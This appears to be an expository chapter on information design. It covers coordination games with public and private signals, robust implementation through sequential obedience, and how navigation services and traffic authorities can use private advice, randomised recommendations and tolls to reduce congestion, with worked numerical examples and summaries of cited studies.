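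Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, shows that whether slight private errors remove all but one equilibrium depends on how the errors shrink. He considers a sequence of games in which both public and private signals become ever more precise. The equilibria converge to those under common knowledge whenever the variance of the public signal shrinks to zero faster than the square root of the variance of the private signals. Several equilibria can therefore exist without common knowledge, contrary to what the two-firm game seems to show.

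The square root makes this an easy condition to meet. In the project example, several equilibria are possible if the public variance is below the private standard deviation divided by √(2π):

| Standard deviation of private errors | Several equilibria possible if the public standard deviation is below | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.063 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 0.020 | 20 |

Even when private signals are very accurate, a public signal with nearly 20 times as much error is enough to restore the other equilibria. If public and private signals improve at the same pace, the condition for a single equilibrium eventually fails. Hellwig had already concluded in a 2000 working paper, *Public information, private information and the multiplicity of equilibria in co-ordination games*, that several equilibria survive in the limit as long as some valuable public information exists.

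Hellwig also shows that the same condition determines when *common p-belief* approaches common knowledge. An event is common p-belief if everyone thinks it has a probability of at least p, everyone thinks there is a probability of at least p that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. Common knowledge is roughly the case where p is 1.

The example of the two firms shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the errors in their private signals have a standard deviation of 0.001, and consider the event that both signals are above 0.2. A firm with a signal of exactly 0.2 knows θ almost perfectly but sees only a 50% chance that the other firm's signal is higher. So the chain of beliefs breaks for any p above one half, however small the errors are.

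Now suppose the firms also see a public signal of 0.5. The firm at 0.2 attributes a little of the gap to its own error, so it expects the other firm's signal to be slightly closer to 0.5 than its own. Even this small difference can make it likely that the other firm's signal is higher, because the two private signals are very close together. If the public signal's standard deviation is 0.04, the firm puts a 55% chance on the other's signal being higher. At 0.02 the chance is 70%, and at 0.01 it is 98%. This chance depends on a ÷ √b. As the signals become more precise, it approaches 100% only if that ratio grows without limit, which is Hellwig's condition written in terms of precision.

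The theorem concerns how many equilibrium outcomes are possible, and so how predictable behaviour is. It doesn't compare what a designer achieves with public and private signals, so it doesn't prove that private signals generally steer people better. In the project example, people with only private signals succeed whenever θ is at most 1 − c. If joining costs 0.5, no project that needs more than half of the people gets built. Under common knowledge, people might build every project with θ up to 1, or none with θ above 0. A sponsor who can count on people to coordinate well would rather announce θ, while one who fears they will coordinate badly might prefer private signals.

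### Announcements that people read differently

A public announcement has this effect only if people draw similar conclusions from it. In *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, Kuhle (2013) lets people start with different estimates of θ and know how widely they disagree. If the standard deviation of these estimates is above 1 ÷ √(2π), or about 0.4, there is only one equilibrium, however precise the private signals are. This is a lot of disagreement, since the outcome is open only when θ is between 0 and 1, and it means that few people hold moderate views, which are the ones that make a person's choice depend on what they expect others to do.

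Disagreement about sources can have a similar effect. In Cornand and Heinemann (2005), *Speculative Attacks with Multiple Sources of Public Information*, currency traders all see the same public figures but differ on which ones to trust. Optimists and pessimists act on the figures they favour, and the other traders take that into account. There is a single equilibrium only if at least one figure indicates a currency so weak or so strong that traders needn't care what others do. If every figure indicates a currency between these extremes, traders' expectations of a crisis can still cause one. Cornand and Heinemann conclude that a central bank leaves less room for self-fulfilling crises if it publishes several specialised figures instead of one combined figure.

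### Prices that reveal private information

Precise private signals keep behaviour predictable only if the information in them stays private. Angeletos and Werning add a stage in which people trade a financial asset before they decide whether to attack. Traders with more precise private signals trade more heavily on them, so the asset's price follows the state more closely. Everyone can see the price, so it is a public signal.

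In this model, the precision of the price is a = t² × n × b², where t measures the traders' tolerance for risk and n is the precision of the random supply of the asset, which keeps the price from revealing everything. If t and n are both 1, then a = b². At b = 1, a² is 1 and 2πb is 6.3, so there is one equilibrium. At b = 2, a² is 16 and 2πb is 12.6, so several equilibria are possible. Raising b to 3 would restore a single equilibrium if a stayed at 4. But a rises with b, so a² becomes 81, above the limit of 18.8, and several equilibria remain possible.

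Better private information therefore has the opposite effect from the one it had in the two-firm game. Angeletos and Werning find the same reversal in a setting without a market, where people see a noisy public signal of what others are doing, as in a bank run or a riot.

Morris and Shin test how far this depends on the simple information structure. They give each person two private signals, each of which also contains an error that everyone shares. Publishing the population's average estimate then no longer creates common knowledge of the state, because people can't separate two sources of error using a single number. The price still creates common knowledge as the noise in the market vanishes. They suspect this comes from a special feature of the market model, in which traders end up knowing that they have nothing to gain by trading.

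### Choosing what to know

Hellwig and Veldkamp (2006), in *Knowing What Others Know*, let people choose whether to buy information before they play the number-matching game. If r is positive, a signal becomes more valuable as more people buy it, and for a range of prices, everyone buying and nobody buying are both equilibria. If r is negative, the signal loses value as more people buy it, and people prefer to know different things from each other.

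They also consider a newspaper that everyone reads from the beginning, stopping wherever they like. An item that others have read is public information, and an item further on is private to whoever reads that far. If r is 0.5, an extra item is worth four times as much when others have read it too. Readers therefore want to stop where everyone else stops, and many stopping points are equilibria.

With r at −1, the extra item is worth four times as much if nobody else has read it. No stopping point then satisfies everyone, because each reader wants to read either more or less than the others. When people instead choose how much private research to do, there is only one equilibrium, even with complements. A designer who wants people to coordinate can therefore expect them to look for public announcements, as long as they think others are looking too.

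### What people do in the laboratory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested whether public information makes behaviour unpredictable. They ran 25 sessions with 15 participants each in Frankfurt and Barcelona, with 345 students in total. In each decision, students chose between a safe option, which paid 20 or 50 points depending on the stage, and a risky one. The risky option paid Y points, a number the computer drew between 10 and 90, but only if enough of the 15 chose it. In most sessions the number needed was (80 − Y) ÷ 4, so when Y was 50, at least eight people had to choose the risky option.

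With a safe payoff of 20 and any Y between 20 and 76, it was an equilibrium for everyone to choose the safe option and also for everyone to choose the risky one. The students saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw only a private signal within 10 points of Y. In all sessions, students made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds and learned the results after every round.

In both kinds of session, students switched to the risky option above some threshold. These thresholds varied about as much from session to session under both conditions, so public information didn't make them less predictable. Groups that saw Y coordinated quickly, chose the risky option successfully more often and earned more. Their thresholds lay between the safe payoff, above which the risky option can pay more, and the higher threshold that global-game theory predicts. The published version, *The Theory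 of Global Games on Test* (2004), describes the differences between the two conditions as small and reports that thresholds were closer to the theory under private information.

So the several equilibria that theory allows under public information didn't make behaviour erratic in this experiment. The public signal would have slightly helped a designer who wanted people to take the joint risk, but it would also have led to more attacks on a central bank defending its currency. The experiment doesn't test the condition a² ≤ 2πb, because it compared exact public information with noisy private information and never gave anyone both.

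Cornand and Heinemann gave people both kinds of signal in 18 sessions with 288 participants in Strasbourg. In each period, the computer paired participants at random and drew a state between 50 and 450. Both members of a pair saw the same public signal, and each also saw a private signal. Every signal was within 10 points of the state. Participants lost points when the number they chose was far from the state, from their partner's number, or both, depending on r.

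In equilibrium, the public signal's weight is 1 ÷ (2 − r). Cornand and Heinemann compare this with *level-2 reasoning*. A level-1 player overlooks that the public signal is a better guide to the partner's beliefs and weighs both signals equally. A level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player.

| r | Public weight in equilibrium | Public weight with level-2 reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
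| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 (as r approaches 1) | 0.75 |

When r was 0, participants weighed the two signals equally, as they should. When r was 0.25 or 0.5, they gave more weight to the public signal, but less than in equilibrium and closer to what level-2 reasoning predicts. When r was 1, only matching the partner mattered, and both could have earned the maximum score by choosing the public signal. They still gave some weight to their private signals and so failed to coordinate fully. In a separate stage, participants stated what they thought their partners believed, and underestimated how informative the public signal was about those beliefs. This error explains only part of the gap between their choices and equilibrium.

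If real people reason like level-2 players, the warning about public information is much weaker. Cornand and Heinemann recalculate welfare for such players and find that a more precise public signal always helps in the original model. When society benefits from coordination, more precise private signals, rather than public ones, can do harm. They had argued earlier that a central bank should sometimes give its most precise information to only a fraction of traders, to limit overreaction. With level-2 players, the best fraction is larger, and if the bank's information is more precise than the traders' own, the bank should tell everyone.

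## When the designer cannot choose the equilibrium

Obedience makes following the advice an equilibrium, but there may be others, and people may settle on one that the designer dislikes. The two-firm investment game with ε = +0.1 has this problem. Under the best public scheme, the government announces "invest" in every good state and in 44% of bad ones, which makes a firm just willing to invest if the other does. A firm that hears "invest" puts the chance of the good state at 9/13. If the other firm stays out, investing pays 9/13 × 0.3 − 4/13 × 1 = −0.1, so the firm stays out too. There is therefore a second equilibrium in which neither firm ever invests, even in the good state.

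*Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) studies a designer who expects people to play the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. When actions are strategic complements and the designer wants as many people as possible to act, this is the equilibrium in which the fewest people act. People reach it if everyone starts by staying out and switches only when acting is better for them given who has already switched. Habit is one reason to expect this, since firms that have never invested may treat staying out as the default.

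### What the government can guarantee

A public announcement must now persuade a firm that expects the other to stay out. If p is again the share of bad states in which a firm hears "invest", the firm obeys only if 0.3 − p is positive, so the government can guarantee just under 30%, the same as with a single firm. The private scheme that reached 40% by never misleading both firms at once also fails, because 0.3 − 0.4 is negative.

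The government can do better by making one firm the leader. It tells firm 1 to invest in just under 30% of bad states, few enough that firm 1 obeys whatever it expects firm 2 to do. Firm 2 can work out that firm 1 will obey and will always invest in the good state, which makes firm 2's own investment worth 0.4 there. The government can then mislead firm 2 in the same 30% of bad states, where firm 2 loses 0.9, and in another 13%, where it invests alone and loses 1. At that point firm 2 breaks even, since 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.13 × 1 = 0. Firm 2 therefore invests in up to 43% of bad states, and the average for the two firms is 36.5%. The messages have to be private, because firm 2 would stay out if it saw that firm 1 had not been told to invest.

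Firm 1 gets no benefit from firm 2's investment in this calculation, although the two usually invest together. The government can use some of that slack by leaving both firms unsure which of them is the leader.

### Sequential obedience

Suppose the government invites firms to invest in some order, which it draws at random by a rule that may depend on the state. A firm learns that it has an invitation but not its place in the order. The rule satisfies *sequential obedience* if every invited firm strictly gains, on average, by investing when it expects only the firms before it to invest. In symbols, for each firm i,

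Σ P(θ) × σ(order | θ) × [i's gain from investing in state θ if only earlier firms invest] > 0,

where σ(order | θ) is the probability of an order in state θ, and the sum runs over all states and all orders that include firm i. Ordinary obedience has the same form but lets each firm count on everyone who has an invitation.

In the investment game, suppose the government invites both firms in every good state and in a share p of bad ones, and tosses a coin to decide their order. Each firm is equally likely to be first or second, so on average it gains (0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.35 in the good state and loses (1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.95 in the bad one. The condition is 0.35 − 0.95 × p > 0, so p can be anything below 7/19, or about 37%.

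Morris and colleagues prove that any result a designer achieves in the worst equilibrium satisfies sequential obedience. For any scheme, their proof starts with all firms staying out, and the firms then take turns switching to investing whenever a message makes that strictly profitable. Each switch is profitable given the switches before it, so the switches are also profitable on average, which is what the condition requires.

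No scheme beats 7/19. In the good state, the two switches gain 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 in total, whichever firm goes first. In the bad state, two firms investing together lose 0.95 each, and a firm investing alone loses 1. The gains can therefore cover at most 0.7 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.74 investments per bad state, or 7/19 ≈ 0.37 per firm. The scheme with a fixed leader falls slightly short of this bound because firm 2 sometimes invests alone.

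### How the chain works

Both firms choose at the same time. To make them reason as if they chose in sequence, the government sends them numbers instead of plain advice.

In the good state, and in 36% of bad states, the government draws a starting number from 1, 2, 3, and so on. The number 1 has a probability of 0.1%, and each later number is very slightly less likely than the one before. A coin toss decides which firm gets the starting number, and the other firm gets the next number up. In the other 64% of bad states, both firms hear "stay out". In 1% of good states, the government instead gives both firms the number 1, which starts the chain.

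- A firm with number 1 is about 98% sure that the state is good, because the number 1 is so rare otherwise. It invests whatever the other firm does.
- A firm with number 2 knows that the other has 1 or 3, with almost equal odds. A rival with number 1 will invest, and at worst a rival with number 3 won't. Counting good states as 0.99 because of the exception, investing is worth 0.99 × 0.35 − 0.36 × 0.95 = 0.0045, so the firm invests.
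- A firm with number 3 knows that the other has 2 or 4. It has just worked out that a rival with number 2 will invest, so it faces the same sum and invests too.

The same argument applies to each number in turn. A firm that is told "stay out" knows that the state is bad and stays out. In the only equilibrium, therefore, both firms invest whenever they receive a number, and the government can get as close as it likes to 7/19 by making the exception rarer.

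The table shows how often a firm invests in the bad state under each scheme. In the rows with a zero, it doesn't invest in the good state either.

| Scheme for ε = +0.1 | Designer's preferred equilibrium | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Public, "invest" in 44% of bad states | 44% | 0% |
| Private, never to both firms | 40% | 0% |
| Public, "invest" in just under 30% of bad states | 30% | 30% |
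| Private, firm 1 leads (average) | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Private, numbered messages | 37% | 37% |

When the firms' investments are complements and the government cannot choose the equilibrium, private messages work better than a public announcement, the reverse of the result when it can. The advantage of private messages grows as each firm's investment matters more to the other. With ε = 0.5, a public announcement can guarantee investment 30% of the time and numbered private messages 73%, while a government that could choose the equilibrium would get both firms to invest all the time.

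However, a firm with number 500 has to follow 500 steps of reasoning, while the participants in Cornand and Heinemann's experiment behaved as if they took about two. The leader scheme needs only two steps and does less than half a percentage point worse, so it looks more practical here, although it misleads one firm more often than the other.

Morris and colleagues also consider a designer who fears that people will see one another's messages in whatever way does the most damage. Such a designer can do no better than send a public signal, which brings the guarantee in this game back to 30%.

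### Unequal firms and several states

Morris and colleagues illustrate their theory with two firms whose costs of investing are 7 and 8. A firm that invests earns 3 if the other also invests and another 9 if the state is good, and the good and bad states are equally likely. A designer who can pick the equilibrium tells the lower-cost firm to always invest and the other to invest in every good state and 80% of bad ones, so an average of 1.9 firms invest. But this scheme also has an equilibrium in which neither firm invests.

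The designer can guarantee at most that both firms invest in every good state and half of the bad ones, an average of 1.5 investments per occasion. The earlier method gives the same share of bad states, because the two switches gain 2 + 4 = 6 in the good state and lose 7 + 5 = 12 in the bad one, and 6 ÷ 12 is one half. A public announcement could guarantee joint investment in only 2/7 of bad states, because the cheaper firm has to be willing to invest alone.

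Although the firms differ, they always act together in this solution. The designer makes up for the difference in costs by putting the lower-cost firm first with probability two thirds. Morris and colleagues prove that acting together is optimal whenever three conditions hold: the total gain from a series of switches doesn't depend on their order, the players aren't too unequal, and the designer values joint action enough. The designer then only has to choose the states in which everyone acts. It includes every state where the switches bring a total gain, then adds other states, starting with those that lose least per unit of benefit to the designer, until the losses use up the gains.

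For example, suppose the bad state in the ε = +0.1 game comes in two equally likely kinds. In the mild kind, a firm loses 0.5 by investing alone and 0.4 by investing with the other firm. In the severe kind, it loses 1.5 alone and 1.4 with the other firm. The average loss is the same as before. The government gets both firms to invest in every mild state and 17% of severe ones, or 59% of all bad states instead of 37%.

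*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (Farhadi and Chli, 2026) turns this into a fast procedure that scores the states, sorts them and picks a cutoff. In computed examples about vaccination and technology adoption, the procedure matched the exact solution of the linear program. Designs that had to satisfy only ordinary obedience had higher predicted welfare, but that prediction relied on people playing the best equilibrium. These are calculations, so they don't show which equilibrium real patients or firms would play.

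### Private signals first, then a public one

Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, in *On Information Design in Games*, solve the designer's problem in two stages. For each belief the receivers might share, the designer first finds the best result it could get by adding private signals. It then chooses a public signal that splits the prior into such shared beliefs, using the concave envelope as in persuasion with one receiver.

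In the investment game, private numbers can make both firms invest all the time if their shared belief in the good state is above 19/26, or 73%. At that belief, the expected gains from the two switches, 19/26 × 0.7, equal the expected losses, 7/26 × 1.9. The public signal then has to produce this belief as often as possible. The government announces "bad" in 12/19 of bad states and "perhaps good" in all other cases, so it announces "perhaps good" 68% (13/19) of the time. Both firms then invest in every good state and in 7/19 of bad ones, which is the same solution as before.

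The public announcement gives the firms nearly all their new information about the state. Except for number 1, the private numbers hardly change a firm's belief about the state. They matter because each firm can infer something from its number about what the other will do, and this removes the equilibrium in which both stay out. Morris and colleagues note that a finite set of numbers is enough, and that Mathevet and colleagues found a much smaller set of messages that works for two identical firms.

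The 73% belief is also the point at which a firm breaks even if it thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out. Above it, both investing is the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, which is safer when neither firm knows what to expect. *Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection* (Ebert, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) studies public signals for a designer who can count on an equilibrium only if it is risk-dominant. Under that rule, a public announcement would reach 37% in the investment game without any private numbers.

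How cautious a designer should be therefore depends on how people coordinate in practice. In Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels's experiment, the groups that saw the state coordinated well. But they had played together for many rounds, and strangers who choose only once may be more wary.

### Congestion with very many drivers

The bad equilibrium arises with complements because each firm's refusal to invest gives the other a reason to refuse. With substitutes, one firm's refusal makes investing more attractive to the other. When ε is −0.1, the government can cut the private scheme's 20% to 19%. A firm told to invest then gains by doing so even if its rival follows every recommendation, and gains more if the rival doesn't, so following the advice is the only equilibrium.

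When there are few players, strategic substitutes don't guarantee *full implementation*, which means that every equilibrium under the scheme produces the outcome the designer wants. In chicken, one driver always going straight and the other always swerving is an equilibrium whatever the mediator says. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2025) shows that full implementation is possible in many games with so many players that no individual affects the outcome.

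Their result is that when drivers choose among parallel roads that always get slower as more people use them, any scheme, public or private, has only one equilibrium traffic pattern. Suppose the earlier two-road example had two equilibria, with shares f and f′ of drivers on road 1 on a given day. In either equilibrium, no driver can gain by switching to what they do in the other. Adding up these conditions over all drivers and days shows that the average of 2 × (f − f′)² is zero or less, because road 1 becomes 2 hours slower relative to road 2 as its share rises from 0 to 1. The two shares must therefore be equal every day.

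So the five minutes saved by private advice in that example didn't depend on the authority choosing the equilibrium. The authority can divide the drivers into 20 equal groups and send 13 randomly chosen groups to road 1 on bad days and 5 on good days. If some drivers ignore the advice, the road they were supposed to take becomes faster, which gives others a reason to use it.

If routes share roads, there may be several equilibria, but Koessler and colleagues prove that total travel time is the same in all of them as long as no road gets faster with use. An authority that only wants to minimise total travel time therefore doesn't need to care which equilibrium drivers settle on. It might care if it had another goal, such as keeping traffic out of a particular street.

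The same reasoning applies to firms entering a market. In one of Koessler and colleagues' examples, the price is 1 minus the share of firms that enter, and the production cost is 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 otherwise. Under any public signal, firms keep entering until expected profit is zero. A designer can instead privately advise three quarters of the firms to enter when the cost is low and one quarter when it is high. Average profit is then 0.125, and this outcome is the only equilibrium.

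The guarantee fails if an option sometimes gets better as more people use it. Koessler and colleagues describe a platform whose value to each user is 4y when a share y of people join, up to one half, and 4 − 4y beyond that. Staying away always pays 1. Without private messages, the average payoff is 1 in every equilibrium. The designer can split people into two halves and, with equal probability, invite the first half, the second half, or nobody. If people follow the advice, the average payoff is 4/3. But if everyone expects the others to ignore their invitations, joining is worth nothing, so everyone stays away. The same problem can arise with a bus line that runs more often as it gains passengers, so an authority that wants to move drivers onto buses can't count on the result for roads.

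## Route guidance on real roads

In the two-road example, the traffic authority knew the day's conditions exactly, every driver listened to it, and nobody would accept a trip even a minute longer than necessary. A real navigation service estimates conditions from incomplete data, reaches only some drivers, and competes with other services for them.

### From traffic data to a route on a phone

A guidance system first estimates the state of traffic. Google Maps predicts traffic from its users' live data and from historical government data (Wang, 2026, *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*). The system also needs to know how much each road slows down as it fills. *Scalable learning of segment-level traffic congestion functions* (Choudhury and Tsogsuren, 2024) proposes a way to learn this for individual stretches of road worldwide. In a standard formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads,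 a road at capacity takes 15% longer to drive than an empty one, and a road 20% over capacity takes 31% longer.

Route guidance services get much of their data on road conditions from drivers, so a service that steers everyone away from a doubtful road loses this source of information about it. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (2020) shows that a service can do better by telling a limited number of later drivers what the first drivers found than by telling all of them or none.

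Next, the service chooses how much traffic it wants on each road. To minimise total time, it can add a driver's travel time on each road to the delay the driver causes others, then pick the route with the lowest total. In Pigou's example, the two roads have equal totals when half the drivers use each. The University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* applies this method to reducing emissions. The method finds the best routes only if the estimates of added delay are correct, and these are hard to make in real time.

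A navigation service can save a lot of time without giving other people's time full weight. In Pigou's example, a service that counts only half of the delay each driver causes others sends two thirds of drivers down the narrow road. The average trip then takes 46.7 minutes, compared with 60 at the user equilibrium and 45 at the optimum. Similarly, *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, by Çolak, Lima and González, models centralised routing in five cities and finds that moderate concern for the social good is enough to save significant time. Their router assigns the routes, however, whereas a navigation service has to make drivers want to take them.

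It does this by solving for recommendations that satisfy obedience, then choosing at random which drivers get which route. The authority in the two-road example always sent the same share of drivers to road 1 on a given kind of day. *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (2020) also lets the planner randomise the shares, by drawing one of several divisions of the traffic. In one example, in a certain state, the planner sends 75% of drivers to route 1 half the time and 50% the other half. Being sent to route 1 is evidence that many other drivers were sent there too, so a driver who also knew the state would put the chance of the 75% division at 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.5), or 60%.

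Both the service and the drivers measure the response to the service's advice. *Convergence in a Repeated Non-atomic Routing Game with Partial Signaling* (2022) examines how drivers could tell whether the advice is worth following. One way is to follow it every day until they have made enough trips to judge.

### When only some drivers use the service

Suppose only some of the drivers in the two-road example use the service, and the others know only the odds of a good or bad day. The table uses x = 0.8, where the average trip takes 2.4 hours with no information and 2.315 hours at the system optimum.

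| Share of drivers using the service | Average trip if it tells all users the state (hours) | Average trip with the best obedient recommendations (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.400 | 2.400 |
| 20% | 2.340 | 2.340 |
| 40% | 2.320 | 2.320 |
| 60% | 2.340 | 2.318 |
| 80% | 2.400 | 2.315 |
| 100% | 2.400 | 2.315 |

The first users bring the largest gains. At 20% uptake, the service achieves about 70% of the possible saving by telling its users the truth. Beyond 40%, too many informed drivers switch roads at once, and by 80% the benefit is gone. A service that gives private recommendations can avoid this by keeping some users uncertain. It needs only 65% of drivers to reach the system optimum, because the rest all choose road 2, which is better on average, and the service has just enough users to fill road 1 on bad days.

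Savla (2020), in *Implications of Information Structure in Control of Urban Traffic Networks*, studies the same problem on general networks and identifies a class of private signals for which the lowest achievable total travel time never rises as more drivers join the service. If the signal stays fixed, however, users' own trips can take longer as the service grows. In the example, users who know the state travel for 2.1 hours on average when 20% of drivers have the service and 2.4 hours when 80% do.

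Simulations of ordinary navigation apps show a similar peak. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) models individual vehicles and finds that traffic flows better when 30–60% of drivers change route in response to an app. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (Nanni and Pappalardo, 2024) simulates commercial services and finds that as more people use them, drivers concentrate on fewer routes.

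Competition makes it harder for a service to limit how many of its users it informs. Suppose two services each have 40% of the drivers, and both tell all their users the state of the roads. With 80% of drivers informed, everyone averages 2.4 hours, the same as if neither service existed. If one service instead informs a random half of its users each day, its users average 2.35 hours and its rival's average 2.3. The service that eases congestion looks worse than its rival, so it may lose customers. Cianfanelli and colleagues list competition between information providers as a question for future study.

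A service may also misjudge how many people are driving. Suppose there are 20% more drivers than it expected in the two-road example, and it still sends 65% of them to road 1 on bad days and 25% on good days. The mistake adds only about ten seconds to each driver's trip on average. Such mistakes do more harm on roads near capacity, where delays rise much faster than in this linear example. If drivers are also unsure about demand, demand becomes part of the state. On a busy day, the travel time on every road then depends more strongly on the share of drivers using it, and private advice may not reach the optimum even when the two roads are equally good on average.

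### Drivers who put up with small losses

Drivers often fail to find or choose the fastest route. *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (Massicot and Langbort, 2024) cites studies from 2004 and 2005 that confirm this, and models drivers who accept any route that takes at most ε longer than the fastest one.

This tolerance can help a planner. In Pigou's example, where everyone knows the roads and information is useless, an authority could send a tenth of the drivers to the wide road if they would accept a trip six minutes longer than the alternative. Their trip would still take an hour, but everyone else's would drop to 54 minutes. The average would fall by 5.4 minutes, nearly as much as the six minutes they tolerate.

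Without guidance, the same tolerance can make traffic worse. On parallel roads, the average driver loses at most ε compared with the user equilibrium, but a link between two routes can multiply the loss. In one of Massicot and Langbort's examples, drivers split between two outer routes and every trip takes an hour. If they all take the middle route instead, the trip takes two hours, and a driver who switched to either outer route would take an hour and a half. Drivers who tolerate an extra half hour may therefore stay on the middle route and lose a full hour. A chain of such networks can multiply the loss by any factor.

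Massicot and Langbort also work out how much a cautious planner should announce publicly if it expects the worst traffic pattern that drivers would tolerate. If drivers don't care how long their trips take, the planner should reveal nothing. Uninformed drivers must follow the same pattern in every state, and a pattern that is bad in one state may be harmless in another, whereas informed drivers could settle on the worst pattern for each state. At moderate levels of tolerance, more tolerant drivers may call for more disclosure or less, depending on the network.

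### When everyone reacts to old news

Drivers in equilibrium anticipate how others will respond to the news, but real drivers may simply take whichever road their phone shows as faster, based on traffic a few minutes earlier. Mareček, Shorten and Yu (2014), in *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control*, call the resulting oscillation between roads *flapping*.

In their running example, 40 drivers repeatedly choose between routes A and B. If a is the share who take A, then A costs 1.2 + a and B costs 1 + 1 ÷ (22 × (0.08 + a)). The average cost is lowest, at 1.21, when 20% take A. Suppose traffic starts at this split and each driver sees the previous round's costs. A cost 1.40 and B cost 1.16, so everyone takes B, which then costs 1.57. With no one on it, A would have cost 1.20, so everyone moves to A, which then costs 2.20, and the next round they all move back to B. The average cost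 over these alternating rounds is 1.88, 56% above the optimum.

Mareček and colleagues' remedy is to send each driver separate figures, with a different random error added to each. The errors average zero, so the figures are correct on average. If the difference between a driver's two errors has standard deviation σ, the share choosing A in the next round is about

Φ((cost of B − cost of A) ÷ σ),

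where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At the optimum, the cost difference is −0.24. With σ = 0.3, this gives 21% on A, almost exactly the right number, and 0.3 was the best value for the next round in the simulations.

But σ = 0.3 doesn't stop the oscillation. If the share of drivers on A is one percentage point too high, it is about 1.5 points too low in the next round, so the error grows. With σ = 0.6, it is only about 0.76 points too low, and the swings die out. Traffic then settles with about 28% on A, at an average cost of 1.22. In the simulations, traffic settled near the optimum at 0.6 and kept swinging at other values. Mareček and colleagues also prove that each driver's probability of taking A converges from any starting point, but the actual numbers still swing when there is too little noise.

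Unlike in the two-road example, drivers here take the figures in their private signals at face value. Once traffic has settled, the travel cost is 1.48 on A and 1.13 on B, so a driver who understood the scheme would ignore the figures and always take B. The recommendations are therefore not obedient, and the remedy would weaken as drivers came to understand it.

A public message can also break the cycle if drivers interpret it in different ways. Mareček and colleagues consider broadcasting a range of costs for each road. If A's range is 0.5 to 1.5 and B's is 0.8 to 1.3, a driver who chooses by the best case takes A and one who chooses by the worst case takes B. Their follow-up, *r-Extreme Signalling for Congestion Control* (Mareček, Shorten and Yu, 2018), drops the random errors, which an authority might find hard to justify, and broadcasts the lowest and highest costs observed over a recent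 period. In simulations on the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard test case in traffic research, this reduced travel costs considerably below those of the best known equilibrium of a standard model.

Drivers' own inconsistency can have the same effect. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) simulates human drivers sharing the road with fleets of automated cars. Travel times were steadier when the humans merely favoured the faster route than when they always took it.

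### Adding tolls

The traffic authority in the two-road example could only inform drivers, but many real authorities can also charge them. Ferguson, Brown and Marden show in *Information Signalling with Concurrent Monetary Incentives in Bayesian Congestion Games* that combining tolls with public messages can work when neither works alone.

In one example, road 1 takes 1 hour plus the share of drivers on it. Road 2 takes either 0 or 2 hours, with equal odds, plus the share of drivers on it. Drivers who don't know road 2's condition split evenly and average 1.5 hours. No public message alone lowers that average. No toll alone does either, because an even split is the best one for uninformed drivers. But if the authority reveals road 2's condition and also charges a toll on road 1 that drivers value at half an hour, the average falls to 1.4375 hours. On good days, when road 2 has no added delay,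 everyone takes it with or without the toll, and the trip takes 1 hour. On bad days, everyone would take road 1 without the toll and spend 2 hours there. The toll keeps a quarter of them on road 2, which lowers the average trip on those days to 1.875 hours.

A toll that changes with the message works even better. If the authority moves the charge to road 2 on good days, a quarter of the drivers take road 1 on those days, and the overall average falls to 1.375 hours, the system optimum.

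Such tolls also remove the risk that information makes traffic worse. In another of their examples, one road always takes an hour and the other takes as many hours as the share of drivers on it, but drivers don't know which is which. They split evenly and average 45 minutes, which is the optimum, so any message that changes their beliefs raises the average. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if the toll on each road always equals the delay a driver is expected to add there at the optimum, no public message can raise average travel time. This is because drivers then reach the best traffic pattern for what they know, and knowing more can't make that pattern worse. In a numerical example in *Avoiding Unintended Consequences* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden), more detailed information slowed traffic without tolls and sped it up with them.

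An authority can also pay people to take other routes. *Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives* (Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky, 2022) presents an algorithm that offers each driver a reward based on their preferences and current traffic. In experiments, it reduced congestion on highways and main roads by up to 11%. The offers are personalised, but they work by changing payoffs, so they don't depend on keeping drivers uncertain.

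### Computing the best scheme for a network

Even an authority with perfect data may be unable to calculate the best scheme for a whole city. *Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2020) studies a finite number of drivers who decide, before seeing any of the service's advice, whether to follow all of it. If all drivers have the same start and destination, and each road's delay rises linearly with traffic, a computer can find the best private scheme efficiently. The drivers are then interchangeable, so the computer only has to track how many cars use each road. If drivers have different sets of possible routes, the problem is NP-hard, even when there is no uncertainty and each driver chooses only one road.

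In one illustration, three researchers travel from Haneda airport in Tokyo to Yokohama late at night. Road B is fast unless there are roadworks, which happens half the time. An app sends all three down B when it is clear. When there are roadworks, it sends two down road A and one, chosen at random, down B. A researcher sent down B can infer a 3/4 probability that it is clear.

Castiglioni and colleagues argue that drivers who use traffic apps can realistically commit to following the advice, and that contracts could bind some drivers. However, installing an app doesn't oblige anyone to take a particular turning, and a driver who sees a queue ahead can ignore the advice. A scheme that relies on this commitment may therefore work less well on real roads than in theory.

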